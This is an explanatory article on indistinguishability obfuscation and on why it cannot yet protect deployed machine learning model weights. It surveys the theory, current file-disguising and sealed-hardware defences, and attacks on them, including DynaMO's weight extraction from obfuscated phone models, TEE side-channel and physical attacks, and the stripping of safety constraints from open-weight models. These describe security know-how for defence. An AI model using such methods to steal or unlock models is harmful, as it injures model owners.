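# Indistinguishability obfuscation and why it cannot yet protect machine learning models

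## What is program obfuscation, and why would a model's owner want it?

Program obfuscation rewrites a program into a form that people can run but cannot usefully read. Programmers have long done this informally by renaming variables and complicating the control flow, but a patient analyst can usually undo it. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a cryptographic version with a precisely stated guarantee and a security proof. It appeals to owners of machine learning models because they could give anyone a copy to run without revealing what is inside.

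At present an owner cannot do that. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can normally read its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Almost all the money spent on developing a model goes into finding those numbers. The code that uses them is short by comparison and often follows published designs, so a copy of the weights is for most purposes a copy of the model.

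Encryption at rest protects a model's weights only while they are stored, for example on a stolen laptop or a lost backup. To run the model, the processor has to multiply the input by the weights, so the machine must first decrypt them into memory, which requires the key. Whoever controls the machine can copy the decrypted weights from memory or take the key. Some processors can seal off a region of memory from the machine's owner, but that protection depends on the hardware, not on a mathematical proof.

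Most owners of valuable models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface (an API). The customer sends an input, and the server sends back an output. The owner can watch how people use the model, charge for each query and cut off abusers. But *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of such a service cannot verify how the model behaves or keep their data private, and that the owner may filter inputs, alter outputs or swap the model without asking them.

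The alternative in use today is to publish the weights, which gives users privacy and independence but permanently ends the owner's control. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on a published model "effectively meaningless", because anyone who holds the weights can bypass them. Users call one way of removing a model's safety constraints "abliteration".

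### When an owner would want to hand over a locked model

On-device deployment is the clearest case. A model that runs on a phone, car or laptop works without a connection, keeps the user's data on the device and spares the owner the cost of servers. But it also puts the weights on a very large number of machines that the owner does not control, and one capable analyst with one device can extract them.

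Licensing a model to customers raises the same difficulty, though the parties are fewer and richer. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside server, and a bank may not want to share its customers' transactions. Cheng and colleagues cite both as organisations that must now choose between using a weaker model and breaching their privacy duties. Such a customer would like to run the model on its own premises, but the owner would like payment for each use and some assurance that the customer will not resell the file or keep using it after the licence expires.

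An owner might also want to release a model to everybody, under conditions of use. Published models already come with terms of service, but only the law enforces those, and only after a violation. Cheng and colleagues want enforcement built into the model. In their scheme, a user who wants to run the model on an input x first computes h(x), a fingerprint of the input, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the user gets back a permission token for that input only, and the model gives good answers only when the input comes with a valid token. If the fingerprint conceals the input, the owner never sees x. This protects privacy and is enough for billing, but the owner then cannot refuse a request because of its content, so any condition about content would have to be built into the model. Half of the paper's twelve authors list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, which has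 an interest in seeing models distributed this way, though the technical problem they describe does not depend on that interest.

A lock that simply wraps the model in a check, running it only if the token is valid, is easy to defeat. A user who holds the code can find the check and delete it, or tamper with the running program so that the check always passes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner has to entangle the check with the model's own computation so thoroughly that nobody can remove one without ruining the other. They offer iO as one way to do this, at least in theory.

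### How live the threat of theft is

Someone who steals a model's weights gets most of its capabilities without paying to train it, and can run it without the safeguards the developer applies to its commercial service. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the incentive to steal weights grows as frontier models become more powerful and more expensive to develop.

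In December 2026 the Financial Times cited security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the companies stood at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed. A company at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The two people, who are unnamed, described a vulnerability and not a theft. Anthropic responded that defence against state-backed attackers needed more investment, which is consistent with their account.

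A thief could still run a stolen model that had been obfuscated, but could not read or edit its weights. If the owner had built in a condition of use, the thief also could not run the model outside that condition.

People can also copy a model without access to its weights. In distillation, they send it many queries and train a second model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models. The warning concerned six firms, and the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These warnings show how much competitors want the models, but they are not evidence of weight theft. Hiding the weights would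 not prevent distillation, because it needs only a model's answers.

### A model as a circuit

Cryptographers usually define iO for circuits. A circuit is a program written as a fixed network of simple gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A circuit has no loops and accepts inputs of one fixed length. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

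A neural network fits this form fairly well because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions in a fixed order. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes a few hundred gates. The weights are constants built into the wiring, so anyone who can read the circuit can recover them. A language model that writes text runs such a circuit once for each token (a word or a fragment of one) and appends the result to the next input.

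Someone with black-box access to a model can only query it, as an API customer does. White-box access also gives them the code and weights, so they can inspect, alter and rerun any part of the model. The owner wants to give people the model as a file, which normally means white-box access, without letting them learn much more than they could through black-box access.

### What a security proof promises

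An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so cryptographers prove security against efficient adversaries. These are algorithms that can make random choices and whose running time grows at most polynomially in the security parameter. The security parameter, usually written λ, is a number that sets how hard a scheme is to break. An attack that takes λ³ steps counts as efficient, but one that takes 2^λ steps does not. When λ = 128, the first takes about two million steps and the second takes more than 10^38. Increasing λ also increases key sizes, file sizes and running times for honest users, but only polynomially.

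An efficient adversary might succeed by luck, so a proof allows a negligible probability of success. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every fixed number c. For example, the chance of guessing a λ-bit key at the first attempt, 1/2^λ, is negligible. A chance of 1/λ^10 is too large to be negligible, because an attacker could repeat the attempt about λ^10 times, a polynomial number, and expect to succeed.

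With those two ideas one can say what it means for things to look alike. Take two random processes, X and Y, each of which produces a string of bits. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm D that reads one string and answers 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

is negligible. The strings may in truth be very different. All that the definition requires is that no efficient algorithm can make use of the difference.

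For nearly every useful scheme, nobody can prove such a statement outright, because a proof would typically also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem efficiently. The scheme's hardness assumption is the claim that this problem has no efficient solution. The assumption is unproved, but people trust it because capable attackers have tried for years and failed to find one.

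Several results in 2026 weakened that sort of trust. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much of the newer cryptography. One of them gives a quantum algorithm that in theory beats earlier methods on some of the problems behind two American encryption and signature standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The advantage appears only at key sizes far larger than those in use. Anthropic said that this paper lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure,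 while the other three raised its confidence in lattices without it.

Then, on 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and said that the national post-quantum standards were unaffected. These episodes vary widely in seriousness, and none is a practical break of a model's protection. But they show that a hardness assumption can have a weakness from the start that somebody finds only later. An iO scheme typically rests on several assumptions, and its proof guarantees nothing if any one of them is false.

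### Tools that recur in constructions

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient adversary can distinguish from a truly random one. The output is far from truly random, because a seed of λ bits can produce at most 2^λ different strings, a tiny fraction of all strings of the longer length. A pseudorandom function (PRF) extends this idea to a table of values. Anyone with the key can compute the value at any input, but to efficient adversaries without the key, the values look random and independent.

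Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data, and only the key holder can decrypt the result. This is close to what a model's owner wants, because the owner could give away encrypted weights and users could still run the model. But the answers would also be encrypted, so users would need the owner to decrypt them. If the owner gave users the key, they could decrypt the weights too. An obfuscated program has to produce a readable answer while hiding everything else.

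A succinct proof (SNARK) is a short, quickly checked proof that a long computation was done correctly. It lets a small program rely on the result of a large one without repeating the work, which is useful when obfuscating each gate takes a lot of computation.

### Where iO stands

Boaz Barak and six colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2001. In the same paper, they proved that a stronger and more natural ideal, an obfuscated program that reveals nothing beyond its answers to queries, is unattainable for programs in general. iO is a weaker guarantee, under which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have equal size and identical behaviour. Nobody had a plausible way to achieve even this efficiently until 2013, when Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate. It used multilinear maps, a tool for multiplying hidden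 values together and testing whether the result is zero, but later attacks broke the assumption its security relied on. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from well-studied assumptions, one of which a large quantum computer would break. Their work gave the first solid grounds for believing that iO exists, but the known constructions remain far from practical, even for very small programs.

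## What does indistinguishability obfuscation guarantee?

Barak and his colleagues proved in 2001 that the stronger ideal, called virtual black-box obfuscation, is unattainable. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) gives the full proof, which is short and makes the rather odd definition of iO easier to understand.

### The ideal of a virtual black box

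An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into another circuit, O(C), with the same behaviour. The virtual black-box property compares what two algorithms can find out about C. The attacker, A, receives the code of O(C) and can run it, dissect it or alter it. The simulator, S, learns only the size of C and the answers to whatever queries it makes. The property holds if every efficient attacker A has an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C, the difference

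|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]|

is negligible. The superscript means that S can query C.

Both algorithms output a single bit, such as a guess at whether a password stored in C begins with a 1. A definition that allowed longer outputs would fail because the attacker could output O(C), a working copy of the program. If C computes a pseudorandom function, for example, a simulator that can only query C could not produce such a copy, because the answers it receives do not help it predict the rest. Barak and colleagues used the one-bit version because it is the easiest to satisfy, so ruling it out would also rule out the stronger versions.

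### Why no obfuscator achieves it for every program

The proof starts with two programs that share two random secret strings, a and b, each k bits long. The first program, the vault, returns b on the input a and a string of k zeros on every other input. The second program, the tester, takes a program P as its input. It runs P on a for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

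Suppose an attacker has obfuscated copies of the vault and the tester. The attacker can give the obfuscated vault to the obfuscated tester as input without understanding either program. Since obfuscation preserves behaviour, the vault still maps a to b and the tester outputs 1. If the vault is replaced with a dummy that returns zeros on every input, the tester outputs 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 1/2^k. The attacker can therefore tell a real vault from a dummy almost every time.

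Someone who can only send queries has almost no chance of doing this. The vault returns zeros until they guess a. They can send their own programs to the tester, but a program written without knowing the secrets maps a to b with probability 1/2^k. To succeed reliably, they would need to send the vault's code, which queries do not reveal. If k = 128, the chance that any of a billion queries succeeds is below one in 10^29.

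To turn this into a theorem about one program, Barak and colleagues combined the vault and the tester, adding an input bit that selects which of them runs. An attacker with the code can fix that bit to each value in turn, recover working versions of both programs, and proceed as before.

A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, so when the tester is a circuit, the obfuscated vault may be too long for it to accept. Barak and colleagues therefore redesigned the tester to supply encryptions of the bits of a, compute any single gate on encrypted bits, and reveal a to anyone who submits encrypted bits that decrypt to b. An attacker who holds the vault's circuit can evaluate it gate by gate on the encrypted a, however large the circuit is. Someone limited to queries can obtain the same encrypted bits but has no circuit to evaluate on them.

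The encryption requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The theorem does not have to assume that such functions exist, because an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator could be used to build one, and the counterexample could then be built from it.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem rules out a single obfuscator that works for all programs. Barak and colleagues also built programs whose complete original source anyone can recover from any program with the same behaviour, so a cleverer obfuscation technique would not protect them. The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or may err with small probability on each input. If factoring large numbers is hard, there are counterexamples even among constant-depth circuits built from threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

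But the counterexamples are contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could protect some useful class of programs. An obfuscator can certainly protect any program that people can reconstruct exactly from queries, since the code reveals nothing more than the queries do. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) also reviews several ways to obfuscate a password check, which outputs 1 on one secret string p and 0 on everything else. The simplest stores only R(p), where R is an idealised random function that anyone can query, and accepts x when R(x) = R(p). For most programs between these examples and the counterexamples, nobody knows whether virtual black-box obfuscation is possible.

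### The definition of iO

The definition of iO does not compare a program's code with queries to it. It compares two obfuscated programs with each other. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes a security parameter λ and a circuit C, and meets three conditions:

- Correctness: the circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: the size of iO(C) is at most some fixed polynomial in λ and the size of C.
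- Indistinguishability: if C0 and C1 have the same size and C0(x) = C1(x) for every input x, then iO(C0) and iO(C1) are computationally indistinguishable.

The sizes must match because the size of an obfuscated circuit can reveal the size of the original. An owner can make two circuits equal in size by padding the smaller one with gates that do nothing. The slowdown only has to be polynomial, so λ^10 satisfies the condition even though no computer could run the result.

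For a small example, take the majority function on three bits, which outputs 1 when at least two of x, y and z are 1. Here are two ways to compute it with four gates:

C0 = (x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y))

C1 = (x AND y) OR (z AND (x XOR y))

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The circuits differ only in that gate, and the table shows that they give the same output for every input.

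| x y z | x OR y | x XOR y | C0 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The OR and XOR gates disagree only when x and y are both 1, and in that case x AND y already makes the output 1. Anyone who reads the plain circuits can see which one uses XOR. After obfuscation, an efficient analyst who has both original circuits can do only negligibly better than guessing which one was obfuscated. But iO does not hide the majority function itself, since running the obfuscated circuit on all eight inputs reveals its truth table.

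Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, explain the definition through canonical forms. For example, the polynomial (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 expands to a sum of eight terms that begins 32x^15y + 1120x^13y^3. Expanding every polynomial would hide how each was first written, but the expanded form can be exponentially longer than the original. iO instead produces a "pseudocanonical" form. After obfuscation, two versions of the same program still differ, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, much as none can tell a pseudorandom string from a random one.

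### An obfuscator that is perfect and nearly useless

iO is easy to build if running time is unlimited. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size as C in a fixed order and outputs the first one that gives the same output as C on every input. Barak and colleagues gave this construction along with the definition. In the example above, C0 and C1 become the same four-gate circuit, so even an adversary with unlimited time could not tell which was the original.

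The construction is too slow to use, because checking a single candidate on every input of a circuit with 100 input bits takes about 10^30 evaluations. But its existence proves that the vault-and-tester argument cannot rule out iO, because that argument applies even to obfuscators with unlimited time.

This obfuscator also exposes a weakness in the definition. Its output is an ordinary, unscrambled circuit. If C comes first in the order among the circuits that compute its function, the obfuscator returns C unchanged. An attacker can then read every gate, yet the obfuscator still meets the definition of iO.

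If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the first equivalent circuit, so efficient iO would exist even though almost all other cryptography would collapse. Any proof that efficient iO is impossible would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, and iO alone does not imply that any problem is hard. Jain, Lin and Sahai note that if NP problems are hard in a suitable sense, iO does yield one-way functions, and most applications need both iO and one-way functions.

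Goldwasser and Rothblum gave strong evidence that an efficient obfuscator cannot be perfect in the same way, with exactly the same distribution of outputs for C0 and C1. Suppose a perfect one existed. Take a logical formula φ, and a formula ψ of the same size that is false under every assignment of its variables. If φ is also always false, the two formulas compute the same function, so their obfuscations have the same distribution. Some string of random bits for φ and some string for ψ must then produce the same output. Those two strings are a short proof that no assignment satisfies φ, and anyone can check it by running the obfuscator twice. If some assignment does satisfy φ, no such pair exists, because the obfuscated circuits compute different functions.

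Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Goldwasser and Rothblum extended the argument to distributions that are only close, with a similarly implausible consequence. An efficient iO scheme for general circuits therefore almost certainly protects only against efficient adversaries, and its security must depend on hardness assumptions.

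### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

No obfuscator can do fundamentally better than an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. The iO guarantee still looks weak, because an obfuscator can meet it by outputting a readable circuit.

Let O be any other obfuscator, and suppose it turns a program P into a program O(P) of size q. Pad P with idle gates until it also has size q, and call the result P*. P* and O(P) have equal size and identical behaviour, so by the definition of iO, no efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(P*) from iO(O(P)).

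Now suppose an attacker can extract some fact about P from iO(P*). The same attack must work about equally well on iO(O(P)), because otherwise its success rate would distinguish the two. But iO is an efficient public algorithm that needs no secret, so anyone who holds O(P) can compute iO(O(P)) and apply the attack to learn the fact. O(P) therefore doesn't hide that fact either, which means iO(P*) hides whatever O(P) hides.

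The owner does not need to run O or even know what it is. O could be a scheme that nobody has invented yet, or one too slow to use, provided that the owner pads P to the size of the program O would have produced.

Barak and colleagues stated the result for pairs of programs. Let P0 and P1 be programs of equal size, not necessarily with the same behaviour, and let P0* and P1* be their padded versions. For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient attacker A′ such that

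|Pr[A(iO(P0*)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(P1*)) = 1]| ≤ |Pr[A′(O(P0)) = 1] − Pr[A′(O(P1)) = 1]| + a negligible amount.

The attacker A′ applies iO to whatever it receives and then runs A.

Goldwasser and Rothblum define an obfuscator as best-possible if some efficient simulator, given any circuit C2 of the same size and behaviour as C1, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm L can learn from the obfuscation of C1. An efficient iO scheme meets this definition because the simulator can obfuscate C2 itself and run L on the result. Conversely, suppose an obfuscator is best-possible, and let L output the obfuscated circuit it receives. The simulator's output on C2 must then be indistinguishable from the obfuscations of both C1 and C2, so the two obfuscations are indistinguishable from each other. The two definitions are therefore equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

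Password checks show why this is useful. Goldwasser and Rothblum cite an obfuscator that hides the password in such a check if a strong version of a standard assumption about discrete logarithms holds. Under the same assumption, any iO scheme also hides the password if the check is sufficiently padded, without a separate proof for each scheme.

"Best possible" is only a relative guarantee, and Goldwasser and Rothblum gave an example in which the best possible obfuscation is worthless. Suppose that programs must take the form of an ordered decision diagram, a flowchart that reads the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Every such diagram has a unique smallest equivalent, which an efficient algorithm can find. The smallest diagram therefore reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't learn from any equivalent diagram, so an obfuscator that outputs it is best-possible among diagrams. Yet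 the smallest diagram for a password check reveals the password, which means an attacker could extract the password from any other diagram for that check too. Circuits are a richer format, and some circuits for a password check appear to hide the password, so iO for circuits must hide it as well as they do.

### Where the guarantee stops

The indistinguishability condition applies only to programs that agree on every input. Deleting two gates from C0 leaves z AND (x OR y), which differs from majority only when x = y = 1 and z = 0. Even if the new circuit is padded back to its original size, the definition doesn't require the two obfuscated circuits to be indistinguishable. That hardly matters here, since anyone can find the difference by trying all eight inputs. It matters a good deal when inputs are long and the exceptional input is secret, as in a program that does something special only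 when it receives a particular 128-bit token.

The definition also doesn't specify any secret that an obfuscated program must hide. To prove that iO hides a particular secret, cryptographers usually look for another program of the same size and behaviour that does not contain it. This is easy if a circuit carries a secret constant in gates that never affect the output. Replacing the constant with zeros leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the obfuscated circuit cannot reveal the constant to an efficient attacker. It is harder to prove that iO hides a constant that affects the outputs, as a model's weights do, and sometimes it is impossible. Every program equivalent to the vault-and-tester program reveals its secrets, so iO cannot protect them.

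Jain, Lin and colleagues (2023) say in *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* that the guarantee is weak and unintuitive, and that applications need convoluted techniques to work around it. Researchers have sought a stronger guarantee in two ways.

### Differing-inputs obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a definition that covers circuits that behave differently. In differing-inputs obfuscation, anyone who can tell the obfuscations of C0 and C1 apart must be able to find an input on which C0 and C1 disagree. If no efficient algorithm can find such an input, none can tell the obfuscated circuits apart. Every differing-inputs obfuscator is also an indistinguishability obfuscator, because no such input exists when the circuits agree everywhere.

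Ordinary iO already achieves part of this. Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass showed in 2013 that it gives the stronger guarantee whenever the circuits differ on only polynomially many inputs. In the simplest case, they differ on one input, x*. With inputs treated as numbers, let M_t be a circuit that computes C1 on inputs below t and C0 on all others. Then M_t behaves exactly like C0 if t is at most x*, and exactly like C1 if t is greater. Suppose some algorithm can tell iO(C0) from iO(C1), with all the circuits padded to the same size. Running it on iO(M_t) reveals whether t is greater than x*, so a binary search over t finds x* in about as many rounds as the input has bits. Therefore, if x* is infeasible to find, no efficient algorithm can tell the obfuscations apart.

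This guarantee is enough to hide a message behind a secret token. The circuit stores the message and a one-way fingerprint of the token, and it releases the message only on an input that matches the fingerprint. No two tokens share a fingerprint, so only the correct token makes this circuit behave differently from one that never releases anything, and reading the plain code does not reveal that token. Once the two circuits are padded to the same size and obfuscated, they look alike, so the message stays hidden from anyone without the token. If the plain circuit stored the token itself instead of a fingerprint, the token would be easy to find and the argument would fail.

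In 2014 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Daniel Wichs gave a reason to doubt that differing-inputs obfuscation is possible in general if the attacker can also have side information about the circuits. The problem arises when the circuits differ on very many inputs, all of them hard to find. For example, two circuits, C0 and C1, could both check digital signatures. On a message with a valid signature, C0 would output 0 and C1 would output 1. On anything else, both would output 0. The circuits would disagree on every validly signed message, but nobody could produce one without the signing key.

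The side information is a helper program that contains the signing key. It accepts any circuit, computes a short fingerprint of the circuit's code, signs the fingerprint, runs the circuit on the signed fingerprint and returns the one-bit answer. It returns 0 for an obfuscated C0 and 1 for an obfuscated C1, so the attacker can tell them apart. The attacker can't extract a signature one bit at a time by submitting circuits that leak different bits, because each new circuit has a new fingerprint and so a different signature.

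If some obfuscator can protect the helper so that it reveals only those single bits, then general differing-inputs obfuscation with side information cannot exist. Such protection seems plausible, but nobody has proved it possible, so the result does not rule this kind of obfuscation out. Later work has favoured a restricted "public-coin" version, in which the attacker sees all the random choices behind the two circuits, so a signing key cannot be hidden.

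### Ideal obfuscation, with an idealised hash function

The other route strengthens the black-box ideal. Ideal obfuscation requires a single simulator with only query access to C to produce an entire fake obfuscated program that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the real one. In the plain model, which has no idealized oracles, this is impossible for any program that no efficient algorithm can learn from queries, because the fake would have to behave like C.

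It becomes possible if the obfuscated program can use an idealised outside component. *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (2015) mentions earlier proofs of this kind, in which either impenetrable hardware did part of the computation or an ideal oracle did the algebra behind the 2013 candidate. Jain and colleagues wanted to idealise something more familiar, a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, apparently random string.

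Cryptographers usually idealise a hash function using the random oracle model, in which everyone can query a truly random function but nobody has code for it. Jain and colleagues point out that ideal obfuscation is impossible in that model under any assumptions. Their construction needs the hash function's code because it has to compute the hash inside an encrypted computation.

The pseudorandom oracle model uses a pseudorandom function F. A user picks a key k, gives it to the oracle and receives a public handle h. Anyone with h can ask the oracle for F(k, x) at any x. Only the user who picked k also has a short program that computes the function at every x, while everyone else has to query the oracle.

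To obfuscate a circuit, the owner encrypts k along with the circuit and publishes h. Each step of a run produces a result masked by a hash value, and whoever runs the program must ask the oracle for that value to remove the mask. In the security proof, the simulator plays the part of the oracle. It sees which inputs the attacker is exploring, queries C for the right answers, and chooses hash values that make the fake program give those answers. Jain and colleagues proved that this gives ideal obfuscation for all ordinary circuits, assuming functional encryption. In functional encryption, a key for a function f lets its holder learn f(x) from an encryption of x, but nothing else about x.

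This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the attacker can no longer get the tester to run the obfuscated vault. The vault has to call the oracle while it runs, and the tester is an ordinary circuit that cannot make such calls.

A real program has no oracle, so an owner would have to substitute an actual hash function. Jain and colleagues suggest choosing k at random, setting h = k and computing F(k, x) by applying the standard hash function SHA-3 to k followed by x. Everyone then knows k, but the assumption is that k is useful only for computing hash values, which people could already do through the oracle.

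This assumption is a heuristic, and it fails for some programs. Once the hash is ordinary code, the tester can run the obfuscated vault again and the old attack works. Jain and colleagues claim only that most natural uses of ideal obfuscation should be achievable in practice, and that believing this is no "crazier" than treating hash functions as ideal. Cryptographers treat hash functions as ideal when they analyse widely used signature and encryption schemes, and the known counterexamples there are contrived too. The comparison is fair up to a point, but signature schemes have had decades of attacks to test the heuristic, and general-purpose obfuscators have not. No one has a precise test for which programs count as natural. Jain and colleagues include machine learning models, and hope that an obfuscated model would hide any training data that its predictions do not already reveal.

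## How are deployed models protected now, and what does that protection rest on?

Owners who put a model on a customer's device today do so without a proof that it is secure. They usually disguise the model's file or run the model inside sealed-off hardware. Owners who trust neither method keep the weights on their own servers.

### Disguising the model file

A phone app typically carries its model as a separate file that lists the layers by name, with their weights and connections. Anyone can unpack the app with free tools and read that file. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of stealing such a model into three groups. An attacker can train an imitation on the model's answers, infer its architecture from side channels (physical traces such as running time and memory traffic), or take the app apart and read the whole model. Only the last method reliably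 gives an exact copy, and the paper's tool tries to prevent it.

The tool rewrites models for TensorFlow Lite, a widely used software library for running models on phones. It also rewrites the library, so that the library can still run the disguised file. It makes five changes:

- Renaming replaces each layer's name, such as Conv2D, with a random string.
- Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
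- Structure obfuscation writes false layer sizes into the file.
- Shortcut injection adds connections that the library ignores.
- Extra layer injection adds decoy layers that do not affect the answer.

Disguising a model this way takes little extra computation. On ten models, the disguised versions gave the same outputs as the originals for 1,000 random inputs. With 20 shortcuts and 20 decoy layers added, the average running time rose by about 1%, from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds per thousand inputs, and peak memory use rose by about 20%. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes because the weights had moved into the library, but the library grew by more than the files shrank, so the total size increased by between 3 and 60 megabytes.

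Six of the seven researchers behind the tool helped to break it the following year. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that the disguised library must still use the true weights to compute the right answer. The attack runs the model under software that can insert code into a running program, finds the function that executes each layer, and copies the weights as the function loads them. To spot decoys, it makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged and checks whether the output changes. It then identifies the real layers by comparing their sizes and outputs with those of known layer types. On the same ten models, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights and distinguished real layers from decoys with 99.89% accuracy, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

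The proposed repair multiplies one layer's weights by a secret number a and a later layer's weights by 1/a. The two factors cancel, so the network's output is unchanged, but the original weights never appear in memory. This stops an attacker from learning the original weights. It does much less to stop theft, because an attacker who copies all the scaled layers still has a working model.

Some developers compile a model into machine code instead, and general-purpose obfuscators can scramble that code further. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, tried four such obfuscators on six models and still recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the operators, the basic computing steps of a network. Many obfuscators hide which path a program takes through its code, but a neural network executes nearly the same instructions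 on every input, so a single run exposes almost all of them. Other obfuscators complicate the arithmetic, for example by replacing x + y with (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), which works for integers but not for the floating-point numbers that most networks use.

Zhong and colleagues then built an obfuscator specifically for neural networks. Against existing attacks, it cut the recovery rate to 3.03% for vision models and 47.18% for language models. It also made the models 7.8% to 36.1% slower. Nobody knows how well it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

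Some researchers have stopped relying on secrecy and instead try to limit the damage after one copy of a model has leaked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, note that ModelObfuscator still fails against code analysis. They give each user a slightly different version of the model, so that an input crafted to fool one copy is less likely to fool the rest. This reduced the success rate of such attacks by 49% on average, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the leaked copy.

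### The record of white-box cryptography

White-box cryptography has the narrower aim of hiding one secret key inside a program that uses it. A typical design turns the steps of a cipher into lookup tables with the key mixed in, then scrambles the tables so that the key is hard to extract. Media companies have used the technique to protect films and music on customers' devices.

White-box cryptography has a poor record. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first white-box version of AES, the standard cipher, in 2002. Two years later, Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed how to extract its key in about 2^30 steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Entrants in a 2017 public contest submitted 94 programs with hidden AES keys. Attackers recovered every key, and the longest-lasting program survived 28 days. In *Securing machine learning models*, a study for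 the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin (2020) doubted the security of white-box schemes because so many attacks had succeeded.

Even a secure white-box cipher would not protect a model on its own, since the program would still decrypt the weights into memory. The owner would have to put the model itself into tables. AES is suited to tables because its main substitution step handles eight bits at a time, which takes only 256 entries. A table covering every 32-bit input has more than four billion entries, and a model multiplies an input by a weight billions of times. Goss and colleagues saw no clear way to break those multiplications into steps small enough for tables.

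### Sealed hardware

Some processors can seal off a region of memory from the machine's owner, creating a trusted execution environment (TEE). To protect a model this way, its owner ships the weights encrypted. The processor loads the program into the sealed region and, in a step called attestation, signs a statement of exactly which code is running there. It signs with a key that it protects and that the manufacturer vouches for. The model owner's server checks the signature and only then sends the decryption key into the sealed region.

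The weights are in plain form inside that region, so their protection depends on the region staying sealed. Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* that an attacker can forge an attestation without breaking any cryptographic assumption, by hacking the platform or stealing the attestation key. They cite a survey of 43 published attacks, many of which exploit parts of the processor that programs share, such as caches. A program outside the sealed region can learn secrets from the traces that the protected program leaves in these shared parts. Researchers find new side channels of this kind every year, and manufacturers can block some of them with updates.

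Physical attacks are a harder problem for a model's owner. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used inexpensive equipment to observe the memory traffic of current Intel and AMD server processors and recovered secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys. It also showed that a workload could appear to run under the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) when it did not. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside what these products defend against. That is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, but an owner who ships a model to customers has to worry about attackers who have physical access to the machine.

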